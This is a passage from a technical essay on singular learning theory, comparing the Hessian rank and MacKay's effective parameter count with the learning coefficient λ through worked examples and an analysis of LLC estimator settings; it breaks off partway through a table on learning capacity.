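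MacKay's count never exceeds the rank, so

N_eff(z) ≤ r ≤ 2λ

for every cutoff z. A high count guarantees a high 2λ, but a low count does not guarantee a low one. This requires the Hessian of the expected loss at an exact minimum. Earlier, weight decay held the network abx slightly away from its best fit, and there MacKay's count approached 1.5 although 2λ was 1.

### Splitting the loss into two parts

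Muta and Imaizumi prove that r ≤ 2λ and credit an earlier sketch of the idea to *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), a study of small transformers. In their proof, they find coordinates in which the loss is the sum of a quadratic part and a higher-order part.

Let u stand for the r coordinates with positive curvature and v for the other d − r. For each fixed v near the minimum, exactly one nearby value of u minimises the loss, and it varies smoothly with v. Measure u from that value. The loss then rises quadratically in u, and a further smooth change of coordinates turns the quadratic part into a plain sum of squares:

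L = L(w₀) + ‖u‖² + R(v).

The remainder R(v) is the excess loss when u takes its best value for that v. It is never negative, and its first and second derivatives are zero at the minimum.

Because R cannot be negative, every parameter with excess loss below ε has ‖u‖² < ε. The region where ‖u‖² < ε has volume proportional to ε^(r/2), so the low-loss volume shrinks at least that fast and λ is at least r/2. The smooth change of coordinates does not affect λ.

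The same form gives an exact formula for λ. The integral of exp(−n‖u‖² − nR(v)) is the product of an integral over u and an integral over v. The first shrinks like n^(−r/2). The second shrinks like n^(−λ_R), apart from logarithms, where λ_R is the learning coefficient of R. Multiplying them gives

λ = r/2 + λ_R.

Lin (2010), in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*, proves this addition rule for sums of squares in separate variables. The difference 2λ − r is therefore 2λ_R, which depends only on the higher-order part.

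R is the excess loss minimized over u with the other parameters held fixed, which can differ from the excess loss at u = 0. For example, when the true function is zero, the excess loss of the network ax + b tanh(cx) from the third section behaves like (a + bc)² + b²c⁶. Its Hessian at the origin has rank 1, with the curvature along a. For given b and c, the minimum is at a = −bc, which leaves b²c⁶. For a product of even powers, λ is 1 divided by the largest exponent, so λ_R = 1/6 and 2λ = 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, the value given earlier. Setting a = 0 would instead leave b²c² as the main term, which would add 1 rather than 1/3 to 2λ.

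The theorem does not cover ReLU networks, whose loss need not be analytic. Muta and Imaizumi found that estimates of 2λ roughly bounded the number of large eigenvalues in small networks with GELU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU, but their results for ReLU networks did not clearly support the bound.

### A covering bound for coarse scales

Muta and Imaizumi use the inequality to bound a covering number, the smallest number of functions needed for every function in a set to lie within a distance τ of one of them. Here each function gives a network's loss on each example, and the set includes all networks with parameters within δ of a global minimum w₀. The distance between two functions is the largest difference between their values on any example.

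The theorem assumes that the truth is realisable and that the covariance of the per-example gradients at w₀ is at most a constant multiple of the Hessian, as it is for log loss. Then, for some small δ and constants A and C, the covering number is at most

(1 + 2A/(τ − Cδ²))^(2λ) for every τ > Cδ².

The assumption about gradients makes the slope of every example's loss zero at w₀ along directions with zero curvature. Moving by up to δ along these directions then changes each loss by at most an amount of order δ². At scales coarser than Cδ², one can ignore these changes and cover only a ball in the r curved directions, which gives a bound with exponent r.

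The last step replaces r with 2λ, which can only weaken the bound. The theorem is therefore about the Hessian rank and gives no reason to prefer λ as a measure of complexity.

The bound can fail at fine scales. An example is the network w²x with a true slope of zero, bounded inputs and noise, and |w| < δ. Its slopes w² fill the interval from 0 to δ², so covering them to a fine accuracy τ takes a number of functions proportional to 1/τ. Here 2λ = 1/2, so without its restriction the formula would limit this number to a multiple of 1/√τ.

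The resulting generalisation bound is also weak. With high probability, it limits the gap between test and training loss to

96√(2λAB/n) + Cδ²

plus a small margin, where B is an upper limit on the loss in the neighbourhood. If A and B are both 1, the first term falls below the largest possible gap only when n exceeds 9,216 times 2λ. The second term does not shrink as n grows.

### The upper bound

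The upper bound is usually written as λ ≤ r/2 + (d − r)/4. Lucius Bushnaq proved it in a 2024 forum post, *The Hessian rank bounds the learning coefficient*, by rescaling the parameters. The argument is easiest to follow in terms of volume.

In a small box around the minimum where each curved coordinate u is at most ε^(1/2) and each flat coordinate v is at most ε^(1/4), terms of the form u², uv² and v⁴ are at most of order ε, and higher terms are smaller. A v³ term would be too large, of order ε^(3/4), but it cannot occur at a minimum because it would change sign with v and take the loss below its minimum on one side.

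Every parameter in the box therefore has an excess loss of at most a constant times ε. The volume of the box is proportional to ε^(r/2 + (d − r)/4), and the low-loss volume cannot shrink faster than this, which gives the bound. The first version of the post had (d − r)/3 in place of (d − r)/4, which results from allowing for cubic terms. Dmitry Vaintrob spotted the improvement.

Lin had already proved the bound in 2010 for losses within constant factors of a sum of squared analytic functions, though Bushnaq had not found it in the literature. Lin's version covers realisable regression with squared error and an analytic network.

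The Hessian rank confines 2λ to a narrow range only when few eigenvalues are zero. For a network with a million parameters, 2λ lies between 900,000 and 950,000 if the rank is 900,000, and between 1,000 and 500,500 if the rank is 1,000.

Symmetries can narrow the range. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* considers networks with polynomial activations, at parameters where no unit is inactive or redundant. At these parameters, one can choose coordinates so that some directions follow continuous symmetries, such as rescaling a unit, and leave the function unchanged. The bound then holds with the number of those directions subtracted from d.

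The network abx shows how leaving out a rescaling direction can tighten the bound, and why the condition is needed. When the true relation is y = x plus noise, the original bound at a = b = 1 is 2λ ≤ 1.5. Leaving out the rescaling direction reduces d from 2 to 1 and gives 2λ ≤ 1, which is the exact value. When the true relation is y = 0 plus noise, the origin is also a minimum, but rescaling a and b does not move the parameters there. Leaving out a direction at the origin would wrongly give 2λ ≤ 1/2, since the true value is 1.

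For particular architectures, using more than the rank can give better bounds. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for networks with analytic activations that applies at singular points of the set of best parameters, because bounds from nonsingular points were sometimes far above the known values.

### When the rank equals 2λ

The rank r equals 2λ when λ_R is zero. λ_R is positive unless the analytic remainder R is zero throughout a neighbourhood of the minimum, so r = 2λ exactly when the excess loss near the minimum is just ‖u‖². The best parameters then form the smooth surface u = 0, which has dimension d − r. Minima of this kind are the minimally singular minima introduced earlier.

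Lau, Murfet and Wei (2023), in *Quantifying Degeneracy in Singular Models via the Learning Coefficient*, derive the same form from the Morse–Bott lemma. Around such a minimum, the lemma provides coordinates in which the excess loss is exactly

y₁² + y₂² + … + y_r².

The coordinates along the surface do not appear, so λ = r/2.

Lin gives an example with real data, a table that classifies 132 schizophrenic patients by recovery time and how often relatives visited. The model mixes two groups of patients and has nine parameters. At the best fit, seven directions have positive curvature and the other two leave the model's distribution unchanged, so r = 2λ = 7. The exact log evidence is −273.2. BIC gives −280.8 with all nine parameters and −275.9 with seven, so correcting the count removes almost two thirds of the error.

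The network's first derivatives are sometimes enough to determine the learning coefficient λ. *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* gives a condition on the matrix of derivatives of a polynomial network's function with respect to its parameters. If this matrix has its highest possible rank k at every best-fitting parameter, then λ = k/2.

λ can equal half the Hessian rank even where the set of functions the network can compute is singular. In one example, three separate families of parameters give the same function, and three branches of the set, one from each family, meet there. Each family has full rank 8, so λ is 4, as it is at an ordinary function. The crossing does not change λ because λ depends on the loss near each parameter setting, and nearby parameters give functions on only one branch.

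### Minima that the rank misjudges

If we compare two minima by Hessian rank, we can misjudge how much simpler one is than the other, and even which one is simpler. The last two losses in this table are functions of three parameters.

| Loss | Minimum | r | 2λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ | Line w₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (w₁ − 1)²(w₁² + w₂²)⁴ | Origin | 0 | 1/2 |
| w₁²w₂² | Either axis, away from the origin | 1 | 1 |
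| w₁²w₂² | Origin | 0 | 1 |
| w₁² | Origin | 1 | 1 |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ | Origin | 0 | 3/2 |

The first loss comes from Lau and colleagues. The curvature across the line w₁ = 1 is 2(1 + w₂²)⁴, which is positive everywhere, so the line is minimally singular and λ = 1/2. Near the origin, (w₁ − 1)² is close to 1, so the loss is about the eighth power of the distance from the origin. The parameters with loss below ε fill a disc of radius about ε^(1/8) and area about πε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

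Here the rank and 2λ put the two minima in the same order. The dimension of the set of best parameters would give the opposite order, because it is one along the line and zero at the isolated origin. With a flat prior, and ignoring noise in the training loss, the origin's neighbourhood has about n^(1/4) times as much posterior probability as the whole line. With 10,000 examples, that is a factor of about ten. Lau and colleagues also applied the LLC estimator to 500 simulated data sets of 1,000 examples each, and the average estimate was lower at the origin.

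For w₁²w₂², the Hessian rank overstates the difference between the origin and the other minima. At a distance t from the origin along either axis, the curvature across the axis is 2t², so MacKay's count is 2t²/(2t² + z), which falls to 0 as t does. But 2λ is 1 at every minimum, including the origin. Only the multiplicity m changes, from 1 elsewhere on the axes to 2 at the origin. This lowers the free energy at the origin by log log n, or 2.6 with a million examples, whereas removing one ordinary parameter would lower it by 6.9. The rank also overstates the difference in a network that Muta and Imaizumi analyse, where two minima have ranks 14 and 12 but both have 2λ = 14.

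*Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) describes an algorithm that computes the learning coefficient exactly for any polynomial in two variables with rational coefficients. The number of steps is at most quadratic in the polynomial's degree.

Of the three-parameter losses, w₁² has a higher rank but a lower 2λ than w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴. Within the cube where every parameter lies between −1 and 1, w₁² < ε holds in a slab of volume 8ε^(1/2), and w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ < ε holds in a small rounded region of volume 6.48ε^(3/4). At ε = 0.0001, these volumes are 0.08 and 0.0065. The slab is larger for every ε below 1, so specifying a minimum to any such tolerance takes less information for w₁² than for the quartic loss.

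The order of the two learning coefficients depends on the exponents of higher-order terms, which do not affect the Hessian at the minimum. Replacing the fourth powers with sixth powers would give 2λ = 1, the same value as for w₁². With eighth powers, 2λ would be 3/4, and the Hessian rank would give the correct order.

If minima A and B have Hessian ranks r_A and r_B, the two bounds let us conclude from the ranks alone that A has the lower λ when r_B is greater than (d + r_A)/2. For this conclusion, r_B must be at least 2 with three parameters and r_A = 0, and must exceed 500,500 with a million parameters and r_A = 1,000.

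No choice of the cutoff z makes MacKay's count rank the three-parameter losses in the same order as λ. The Hessian of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ at the origin has only zero eigenvalues, so the count is 0 for every z. The count for w₁² is 2/(2 + z), which is always positive. No other formula based only on the Hessian at the minimum can recover λ either, because w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ and w₁⁸ + w₂⁸ + w₃⁸ have the same Hessian there but different values of λ.

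## Models whose learning coefficient is known exactly

For a few families of models, mathematicians have worked out λ exactly, which allows a direct comparison with the Hessian rank r. The simplest is linear regression with redundant parameters. Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, studied the model

y = xᵀBθ + noise,

where θ holds d parameters and B is a fixed matrix of rank r. Any change in θ that B maps to zero leaves the predictions alone, so the data can determine only r combinations of the parameters.

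With a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise, the evidence has an exact formula, and its complexity penalty is the one MacKay derived. Here that penalty grows like (r/2) log n, so λ = r/2. The Hessian rank, 2λ and the large-n limit of MacKay's count therefore all equal r. BIC's penalty is (d/2) log n, which is too large by ((d − r)/2) log n.

Rao simulated this model with six parameters and sample sizes from 50 upwards, and measured how BIC's error in the log evidence changed with log n. The last column gives the slope of the error when r/2 replaces d/2.

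| Rank r | Predicted slope, −(6 − r)/2 | Measured slope for BIC | Slope with r/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.5 | −2.50 | 0.01 |
| 2 | −2.0 | −1.97 | 0.03 |
| 3 | −1.5 | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| 4 | −1.0 | −0.98 | 0.03 |
| 5 | −0.5 | −0.44 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The agreement is close, though the paper's proposition about this error has the wrong sign. BIC subtracts too large a penalty, so it underestimates the log evidence and the slopes are negative, as in the simulations.

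Rao also proposes estimating λ from data by fitting a line to log evidence against log n and multiplying the slope by −½. This conflicts with the paper's own expansion,

log Z_n = log p(data | best parameters) − λ log n.

Once the first term is subtracted, the slope is −λ, so multiplying it by −1 gives λ. The factor of one half would give λ/2. The subtraction is necessary because the first term changes in proportion to n. With unit noise, that term falls by about 142 between 100 and 200 examples, while the penalty for λ = 1.5 grows by 1.04.

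In another experiment, Rao described the same three-dimensional subspace with three columns and then with six. The exact log evidence was −297.53 with three columns and −297.76 with six. BIC gave −293.80 and −301.75, a difference of almost 8, whereas the penalty based on λ gave −293.80 for both. However, Rao's general proposition about such descriptions is too broad. In its model, every observation has its own random coefficients, so doubling the length of the columns changes the predicted variance. Two sets of columns that span the same subspace can then differ in log evidence by an amount proportional to n.

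### A linear network with eight parameters

In Rao's regression, the redundant directions are the same everywhere, but in a two-layer linear network, which computes W₂W₁x, they depend on the values of the parameters. Suppose both matrices are 2 × 2, the inputs are uncorrelated with mean square 1, and the true outputs are pure noise of unit variance. The excess loss is then half the sum of the squared entries of W₂W₁, so the parameters are optimal exactly when W₂W₁ = 0.

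| Minimum | Hessian rank r | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ invertible, W₂ = 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Both of rank one, with product zero | 3 | 3 |
| W₁ of rank one, W₂ = 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Both zero | 0 | 3 |

If W₁ changes by a small matrix A and W₂ by a small matrix B, the product W₂W₁ changes by W₂A + BW₁ to first order. The rank r is the number of linearly independent matrices that this expression can produce.

If W₁ is invertible and W₂ = 0, the expression is BW₁, which can be any 2 × 2 matrix, so r = 4. If both matrices have rank one, the columns of W₂A are all multiples of one vector, so W₂A has two degrees of freedom. The rows of BW₁ are also all multiples of one vector, so BW₁ has two as well. The two sets of matrices share one dimension, so r = 2 + 2 − 1 = 3. If W₁ has rank one and W₂ = 0, only BW₁ remains, so r = 2. At the origin the expression is always zero, so r = 0.

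The first two kinds of minimum are minimally singular. Near the first kind, the solutions are W₂ = 0 with any W₁. They form a smooth surface of dimension 4, so 2λ = 8 − 4 = 4. When both matrices have rank one, W₁ has three free parameters, and a W₂ that makes the product zero has two more. These solutions form a smooth surface of dimension 5, so 2λ = 8 − 5 = 3.

For the other two kinds, one can use a formula that Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe published in 2005 and that Liu and Suzuki (2024), in *Learning under Singularity*, reproduce. With M inputs, N outputs, H hidden units and a true map of rank s, the case that applies here is

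λ = MN/2 − (M + N − H − s)²/8,

plus 1/8 if M + N + H + s is odd. With M = N = H = 2 and s = 0, this gives 2 − 1/2 = 3/2.

The formula gives the smallest λ at any of the best parameters, so λ is at least 3/2 at both remaining kinds of minimum. Both kinds also have equally good rank-one pairs arbitrarily close to them. Any ball around such a minimum contains the low-loss regions around some of these pairs, so its λ cannot exceed theirs, which is 3/2. Therefore λ is exactly 3/2 at both.

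A direct calculation shows what the Hessian misses at the third kind. After a smooth change of coordinates, one can take W₁ to be diagonal with entries 1 and t. If c₁ and c₂ are the columns of W₂, the excess loss is

½(‖c₁‖² + t²‖c₂‖²).

The two entries of c₁ have positive curvature and add 2 to 2λ. The term t²‖c₂‖² is fourth order, so the Hessian does not include it, but it adds 1 to 2λ.

The Hessian's rank at the origin is zero, which would mean no effective parameters. But 2λ is 3 there, because most of the low-loss volume around the origin lies near the surface of rank-one pairs. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi (2024), in *Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks*, prove that this holds at any depth: when the true map is zero, 2λ equals the number of parameters minus the dimension of the largest solution surface. They therefore call deep linear networks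 "mildly singular".

### How the true map changes λ

If the true map in the same eight-parameter network is invertible, both matrices must be invertible, and r and 2λ are both 4 at every minimum. If the true map has rank one, 2λ is still 4 at every minimum, but r falls to 3 where both matrices have rank one. At those minima, the part of the loss that the Hessian does not capture behaves like a²b², which adds 1 to 2λ and raises the multiplicity m to 2.

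In larger networks, λ depends more strongly on the rank of the true map. A network with three inputs, three hidden units and five outputs has 24 parameters, and Aoyagi and Watanabe's formulas give 2λ = 9, 11, 13 and 15 for true maps of rank 0, 1, 2 and 3. The exact values are therefore awkward to use in practice because, as *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) points out, someone choosing the rank of such a model needs λ for the penalty, but λ depends on the rank they are trying to find.

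In 2024, Aoyagi extended the formula to linear networks of any depth. Lau and colleagues evaluated it for many random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ fell with depth, even though deeper networks had more parameters.

### The toy model of superposition

Elhage and colleagues introduced the toy model of superposition in 2022 to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. In the version that Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, analysed, the network compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them as

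ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

Each input has only one nonzero feature, with a value between 0 and 1. The matrix W has six columns of two numbers each, and b has six entries, so the model has 18 parameters.

The columns of W are points in a plane, and at several critical points of the loss they form regular polygons. For the hexagon, rotating all the columns together does not change WᵀW, but moving in any other direction changes the loss to second order. So 17 of the 18 directions are constrained, and λ is 17/2 = 8.5.

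For the pentagon, λ is 7. The sixth column is zero and its bias is negative, so the network always outputs zero for the sixth feature. Small changes to the two entries of that column and to its bias leave the loss unchanged. These three directions and the rotation make four free directions, which leaves 14 constrained ones.

In a variant of the pentagon, the sixth bias is 1/12, the average value of the sixth feature. The network then outputs this average instead of zero, and changing the column or the bias does affect the loss. This fixes three more directions and raises λ to 8.5, the same as for the hexagon.

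All three critical points are minimally singular, so their Hessian ranks (14, 17 and 17) equal 2λ. Chen and colleagues also study four-sided arrangements, but the loss is not analytic there, so the standard theory does not directly apply.

The difference in λ affects which polygon a Bayesian should favour. The pentagon's squared error is 0.0687 and the hexagon's is 0.0482. If we halve these to get the log loss and ignore terms that don't grow with n, the free energy is lower for the pentagon up to about 1,000 examples and for the hexagon after that. The ignored terms could shift this crossover point considerably. BIC would give both polygons the same penalty, so it would favour the hexagon at every sample size.

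Chen and colleagues sampled from the posterior and confirmed the main transition that the theory predicts. This supports λ over the raw parameter count, but it can't distinguish λ from half the Hessian rank, because the two are equal here.

### Networks with quadratic units

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* derives λ for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their input. With d inputs, p outputs and K hidden units, the k-th output is

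f_k(x) = Σ_j v_kj (w_j · x)².

Each unit has d + p weights, but multiplying w_j by c and dividing its output weights by c² changes nothing. That leaves d + p − 1 constrained directions per unit and gives

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2,

as long as 2λ stays below pd(d + 1)/2, the number of coefficients in p quadratic functions of d inputs. With more units than that, 2λ equals the number of coefficients.

The result requires that no unit has all its input weights or all its output weights equal to zero, and that the units are in general position, meaning that no special algebraic relation holds between them. The solution must also be a smooth point of the set of functions the network can compute, and that set must have the dimension that counting directions predicts.

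The paper applies this formula to modular addition, in which a network adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by a prime p. The input has 2p entries, all zeros except for a one marking each of the two numbers, so d = 2p and the formula gives 2λ = K(3p − 1).

This is too high for these inputs. A unit's response to the pair (a, b) depends only on the sum of one weight for a and one weight for b. Adding a constant to all of the unit's weights for a and subtracting it from all its weights for b leaves every such sum unchanged, so each unit has at most 3p − 2 constrained directions.

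The data also limit 2λ. At an exact fit, the Hessian rank cannot exceed the number of possible inputs times the number of outputs for each, and at the smooth solutions the theorem covers, 2λ equals the rank. One of the paper's networks has p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. It has 53² possible inputs with 53 outputs each, so the rank can be at most 148,877. The formula gives 2λ = 161,792, which exceeds this limit.

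The experiments could not have revealed this error, because they checked only that estimates of λ grew in proportion to p and to K. That growth would look almost the same with 3p − 2 in place of 3p − 1.

The paper also derives λ for two simplified models of early training. Replacing the network with its linear approximation around the initial weights gives λ = r/2, as in Rao's regression. Freezing the first layer and training only the output weights gives a λ of at most pK/2. This bound, which describes a network that has memorised its training data, is about a third of the K(3p − 1)/2 given for a network that generalises, mostly because it does not count the first layer's weights. The formulas therefore do not support the paper's claim that λ falls when a network starts to generalise. The evidence for that claim comes from estimates made during training.

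### Typical and exceptional minima

In the linear networks and the toy model, the Hessian rank equals 2λ at typical minima. The 2 × 2 network with a true map of zero has three smooth families of solutions, one with W₂ = 0, one with W₁ = 0, and one with both matrices of rank one. The Hessian rank and 2λ differ only where these families meet.

But the counts can also differ where all the nearby solutions lie on one smooth surface. One example is a quadratic network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, f(x) = vw²x², when the true function is zero. The excess loss is proportional to v²w⁴, and the solutions are the two lines v = 0 and w = 0.

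| Minimum | Hessian rank r | 2λ |
|---|---|---|
| v = 0, away from the origin | 1 | 1 |
| w = 0, away from the origin | 0 | 1/2 |
| Origin | 0 | 1/2 |

Near the line w = 0, the loss rises as the fourth power of w, so the Hessian is zero at every point on the line. These minima lie on a smooth line but are not minimally singular. Kurumadani (2024), in *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points*, gives a formula for λ at many smooth points of the solution set and checks it against known results for two-layer linear networks.

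This example also contradicts a shortcut in the paper on quadratic networks. The paper suggests that when a solution uses only some of the hidden units, one can replace K in the formula with the number in use. When the true function is zero, no units are in use, so the shortcut would give 2λ = 0. But 2λ is 1/2 or 1 in the table, because moving the unused unit's weights can still raise the loss.

With enough data, the posterior concentrates around the minima where λ is smallest, so those minima matter most. In the 2 × 2 linear network, they are mostly pairs of rank-one matrices, where the Hessian rank is correct. In the quadratic network, they lie on the line w = 0, where the Hessian rank is wrong.

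### Testing the LLC estimator against known values

Exact values also let researchers check the LLC estimator. Liu and Suzuki estimated λ for a linear network with three inputs, three hidden units, four outputs and a true map of rank 3 by comparing average losses at two temperatures. They obtained 6.33, while the exact value is 6. A regular model with the same number of parameters, 21, would have λ = 10.5.

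In *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, Furman and Lau (2024) tested the estimator on much larger deep linear networks, with up to 100 million parameters. They chose the number of layers and the widths at random, and reduced the rank of about half the weight matrices. The estimates closely followed Aoyagi's formula across several orders of magnitude, both at the true parameters and at minima found by ordinary training.

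This is strong evidence that the estimator gives roughly the right value in very large singular models. It is weaker evidence that the estimate is accurate to within a few per cent, because Aoyagi's formula gives the smallest λ among all the best parameters, while the estimator measures λ at one particular minimum. Furman and Lau mention this difference and expect the two values to be close.

The learning coefficient at a particular minimum can differ from the value given by the formula. Suppose a network multiplies two 100 × 100 matrices, one invertible and one of rank 50. Because the first is invertible, small changes to the second can produce any small change in the product, so 2λ is 10,000 at this minimum. The formula for a true map of rank 50 gives 9,375. A perfect estimate would therefore look 6.7% too high, which would be hard to see on a plot covering several orders of magnitude.

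In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) designed a benchmark of deep linear networks in which a single network has minima with different known values of λ. They compared five sampling methods on networks of up to about 100 million parameters. The most accurate was a version of Langevin sampling that adjusts each parameter's step size according to the recent size of its gradients.

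They also explain why such tests are necessary. Existing proofs that Langevin sampling converges generally require the gradient of the loss to grow at most linearly with distance. In a linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so even with two layers the gradient can grow as the cube of the distance. No current theorem guarantees that the sampler works for these networks, although it does well in practice.

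The results also depend on careful tuning. Lau and colleagues found that the step size matters most. If it is too small, the samples don't spread out fully and the estimate is too low. If it is too large, numerical errors raise the estimate. They had to retune the sampler for each range of network sizes, and they discarded the first 90% of each run.

For nonlinear networks, Furman and Lau could check only whether the estimator gave consistent results. On data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples, its estimates for a small ReLU network agreed with those of a slower sampler that uses the full data set at every step. The estimates also stayed the same when they rescaled two adjacent layers by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, although they had to adjust the sampler's step sizes by hand for each rescaling. Neither check shows that the estimates are correct, and Furman and Lau say this can't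 be tested in deep nonlinear networks until mathematicians can calculate λ for those networks.

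## Counts that depend on the scale of the loss

The learning coefficient λ is defined in the limit where the excess loss shrinks to zero, but every estimate of it uses finite data and samples parameters over a finite range of losses. MacKay's count also depends on a scale, set by its cutoff z. On a quadratic loss, the LLC estimator returns exactly half of MacKay's count when the sampler's settings determine the cutoff. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two approaches therefore comes from using different scales.

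### The LLC estimator on a quadratic loss

To estimate λ, one draws parameters w from a density proportional to exp(−nβL_n(w) − (g/2)‖w − w₀‖²) and multiplies the average rise in loss by nβ. Suppose the loss is L_n(w₀) + ½ Σ h_i u_i², where u_i is the distance from w₀ along the i-th eigenvector of the Hessian. The density then splits into independent Gaussians, one for each direction, with variance 1/(nβh_i + g). The average rise in loss along a direction is ½h_i times this variance. Multiplying by nβ and adding up the directions gives

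λ̂ = ½ Σ nβh_i/(nβh_i + g) = ½ Σ h_i/(h_i + z), where z = g/(nβ).

This is ½N_eff(z). With the usual β = 1/log n, the cutoff is

z = g log n / n.

The pull towards w₀ has the same effect as the Gaussian prior in MacKay's calculation, with g in place of the prior precision α. The factor of log n appears because the estimator uses a higher temperature than the posterior.

For the basin with curvatures 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, a perfect sampler with 10,000 examples would return these values:

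| Pull g | Cutoff z | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0009 | 2.21 |
| 10 | 0.009 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.092 | 1.27 |

The true λ is 2.5 in every row. With g = 100 the estimate is half that, since two of the curvatures lie well below the cutoff and a third is close to it. Running the sampler for longer would not help, but using a million examples would raise the estimate to 2.14.

If the pull is so strong that every curvature is far below z, the estimate is close to tr H/(2z). It is then roughly proportional to a flatness measure that Lau and colleagues mention, the average rise in loss from adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to the parameters, which is about ½σ² tr H. They warn that too large a g can overwhelm the loss gradients, and they recommend values from 1 to 10 when the sampler has problems.

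The identity holds only for a quadratic loss. A sixth direction along which the loss rose as u⁴ would add 1/4 to λ but nothing to MacKay's count. With 10,000 examples, it would add 0.247 to the LLC estimate at g = 1, but only 0.10 at g = 100. So the LLC estimate includes the contribution of this direction, which the Hessian leaves out, provided the pull is weak enough.

### Reading published estimates

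Published estimates use very different cutoffs. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) gives the settings for Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. The other settings in this table come from Lau and colleagues, with β = 1/log n.

| Network | g | nβ | Cutoff z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep linear networks, one million examples | 1 | 72,400 | 0.000014 |
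| ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 | 1 | 4,620 | 0.0002 |
| ReLU network on MNIST | 100 | 5,450 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 300 | 10 | 30 |

On a quadratic loss, a direction in Pythia-6.9B would need a curvature of 30 to count as half a parameter, while a curvature of 0.0002 would be enough in the ResNet, so it makes little sense to compare the two estimates. Lau and colleagues sensibly keep the sampler's settings the same within each set of ResNet runs and rely on relative values. But even the ranking of two networks can change with the cutoff, as it did for MacKay's count.

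A low estimate also does not prove that a network is singular, because many small positive curvatures can lower the estimate just as flat directions can. The five-curvature basin is regular, yet its estimate at g = 100 is half its true λ.

In tests on deep linear networks, the estimates agreed well with exact values. Those tests used inputs between −10 and 10 and wide layers, mostly of random normal weights, so the nonzero curvatures were probably far above the cutoff. The tests are therefore weaker evidence about networks whose curvatures are spread across many sizes.

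The length of the sampling run can impose a second, higher cutoff. The samples start at w₀ and spread out gradually. On a quadratic loss, and ignoring noise in the gradients, the variance along a direction after t steps of size η is a fraction

1 − exp(−ηt(nβh_i + g))

of its final value. For the ResNet18 experiments that varied the learning rate, Lau and colleagues list a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷ and runs of 3,000 steps, of which they kept the last 10%. With those settings, a direction with curvature 0.1 would add about 0.23 to 2λ̂, whereas a fully spread-out sample would give it almost 1. The curvature that counts as half a parameter is about 0.26, more than a thousand times the nominal cutoff. Lau and colleagues do warn that a slow upward drift in the sampled loss can mean a serious underestimate.

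*Non-Equilibrium Model Selection via Finite-Time Thermodynamics* (2026) includes such limits in the definition of its coefficient λ_R, which depends on the algorithm, the running time and the temperature schedule. λ_R approaches the equilibrium value only if the algorithm eventually samples the whole posterior.

The trained parameter may also not be at a minimum. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, works out the estimate for a loss that is exactly linear, with slope s. In the notation used here, it is

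λ̂ = −(nβs)²/g.

The samples drift downhill, so the average loss falls below its starting value and the estimate is negative. With 10,000 examples and g = 100, a slope of 0.01 along an otherwise flat direction would subtract 1.18 from the estimate, nearly cancelling the 1.27 contributed by the five-curvature basin. Raising g shrinks this error but also raises the cutoff.

Large language models are unlikely to be at exact minima, so it is surprising that LLC estimation works on them. Chen and Murfet suggest an explanation based on splitting the distribution of text into "modes", patterns of differing strength such as common and rare pairs of words. If the network's losses and gradients hardly depend on the weak modes, LLC estimation can't distinguish the real distribution from a simplified one without them. The trained parameter may be closer to a minimum for the simplified distribution. In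 their account, raising the inverse temperature β makes the estimate sensitive to rarer patterns.

Their theorem requires that the gradient of the loss not change too quickly anywhere the samples go, which limits every curvature there to less than g/(nβ). This limit is the cutoff z, so on a quadratic loss the theorem covers only cases in which every direction counts as less than half a parameter. For the Pythia settings, the limit is 30. Chen and Murfet found no published curvatures for large transformers, but they cite a largest eigenvalue of about 150 for a ResNet with 270,000 parameters.

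### Learning capacity

A different finite-sample count comes from physics. LaMont and Wiggins (2017), in *On the correspondence between thermodynamics and inference*, treat the number of examples n as an inverse temperature. With few examples many parameters remain plausible, just as a hot object can be in many states. A physical system's heat capacity is the rate at which its average energy rises with temperature. The matching quantities for a model with evidence Z_n are

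U(n) = −∂ log Z_n/∂n and C(n) = −n² ∂U/∂n = n² ∂² log Z_n/∂n².

U is approximately the expected loss on the next example, and C is the learning capacity. If log Z_n is −nL − λ log n, then C = λ. Learning capacity therefore approaches λ as n grows, and twice its value should be compared with a parameter count.

At finite n it differs from both λ and ½N_eff. Take a quadratic loss that does not change with n, and a Gaussian prior of precision α centred on its minimum. Up to a constant,

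log Z_n = −nL(w₀) − ½ Σ log(nh_i + α).

Differentiating twice with respect to n and multiplying by n² gives

C = ½ Σ [h_i/(h_i + α/n)]².

This is half the sum of the squares of MacKay's terms, with z = α/n. For the five-curvature basin at the cutoff of 0.092 used above, the terms are:

| Curvature h_i | MacKay's term | Its square |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.991 | 0.982 |
| 1 | 0.916 | 0.838 |
| 0.1 | 0.521 | 0.271 |
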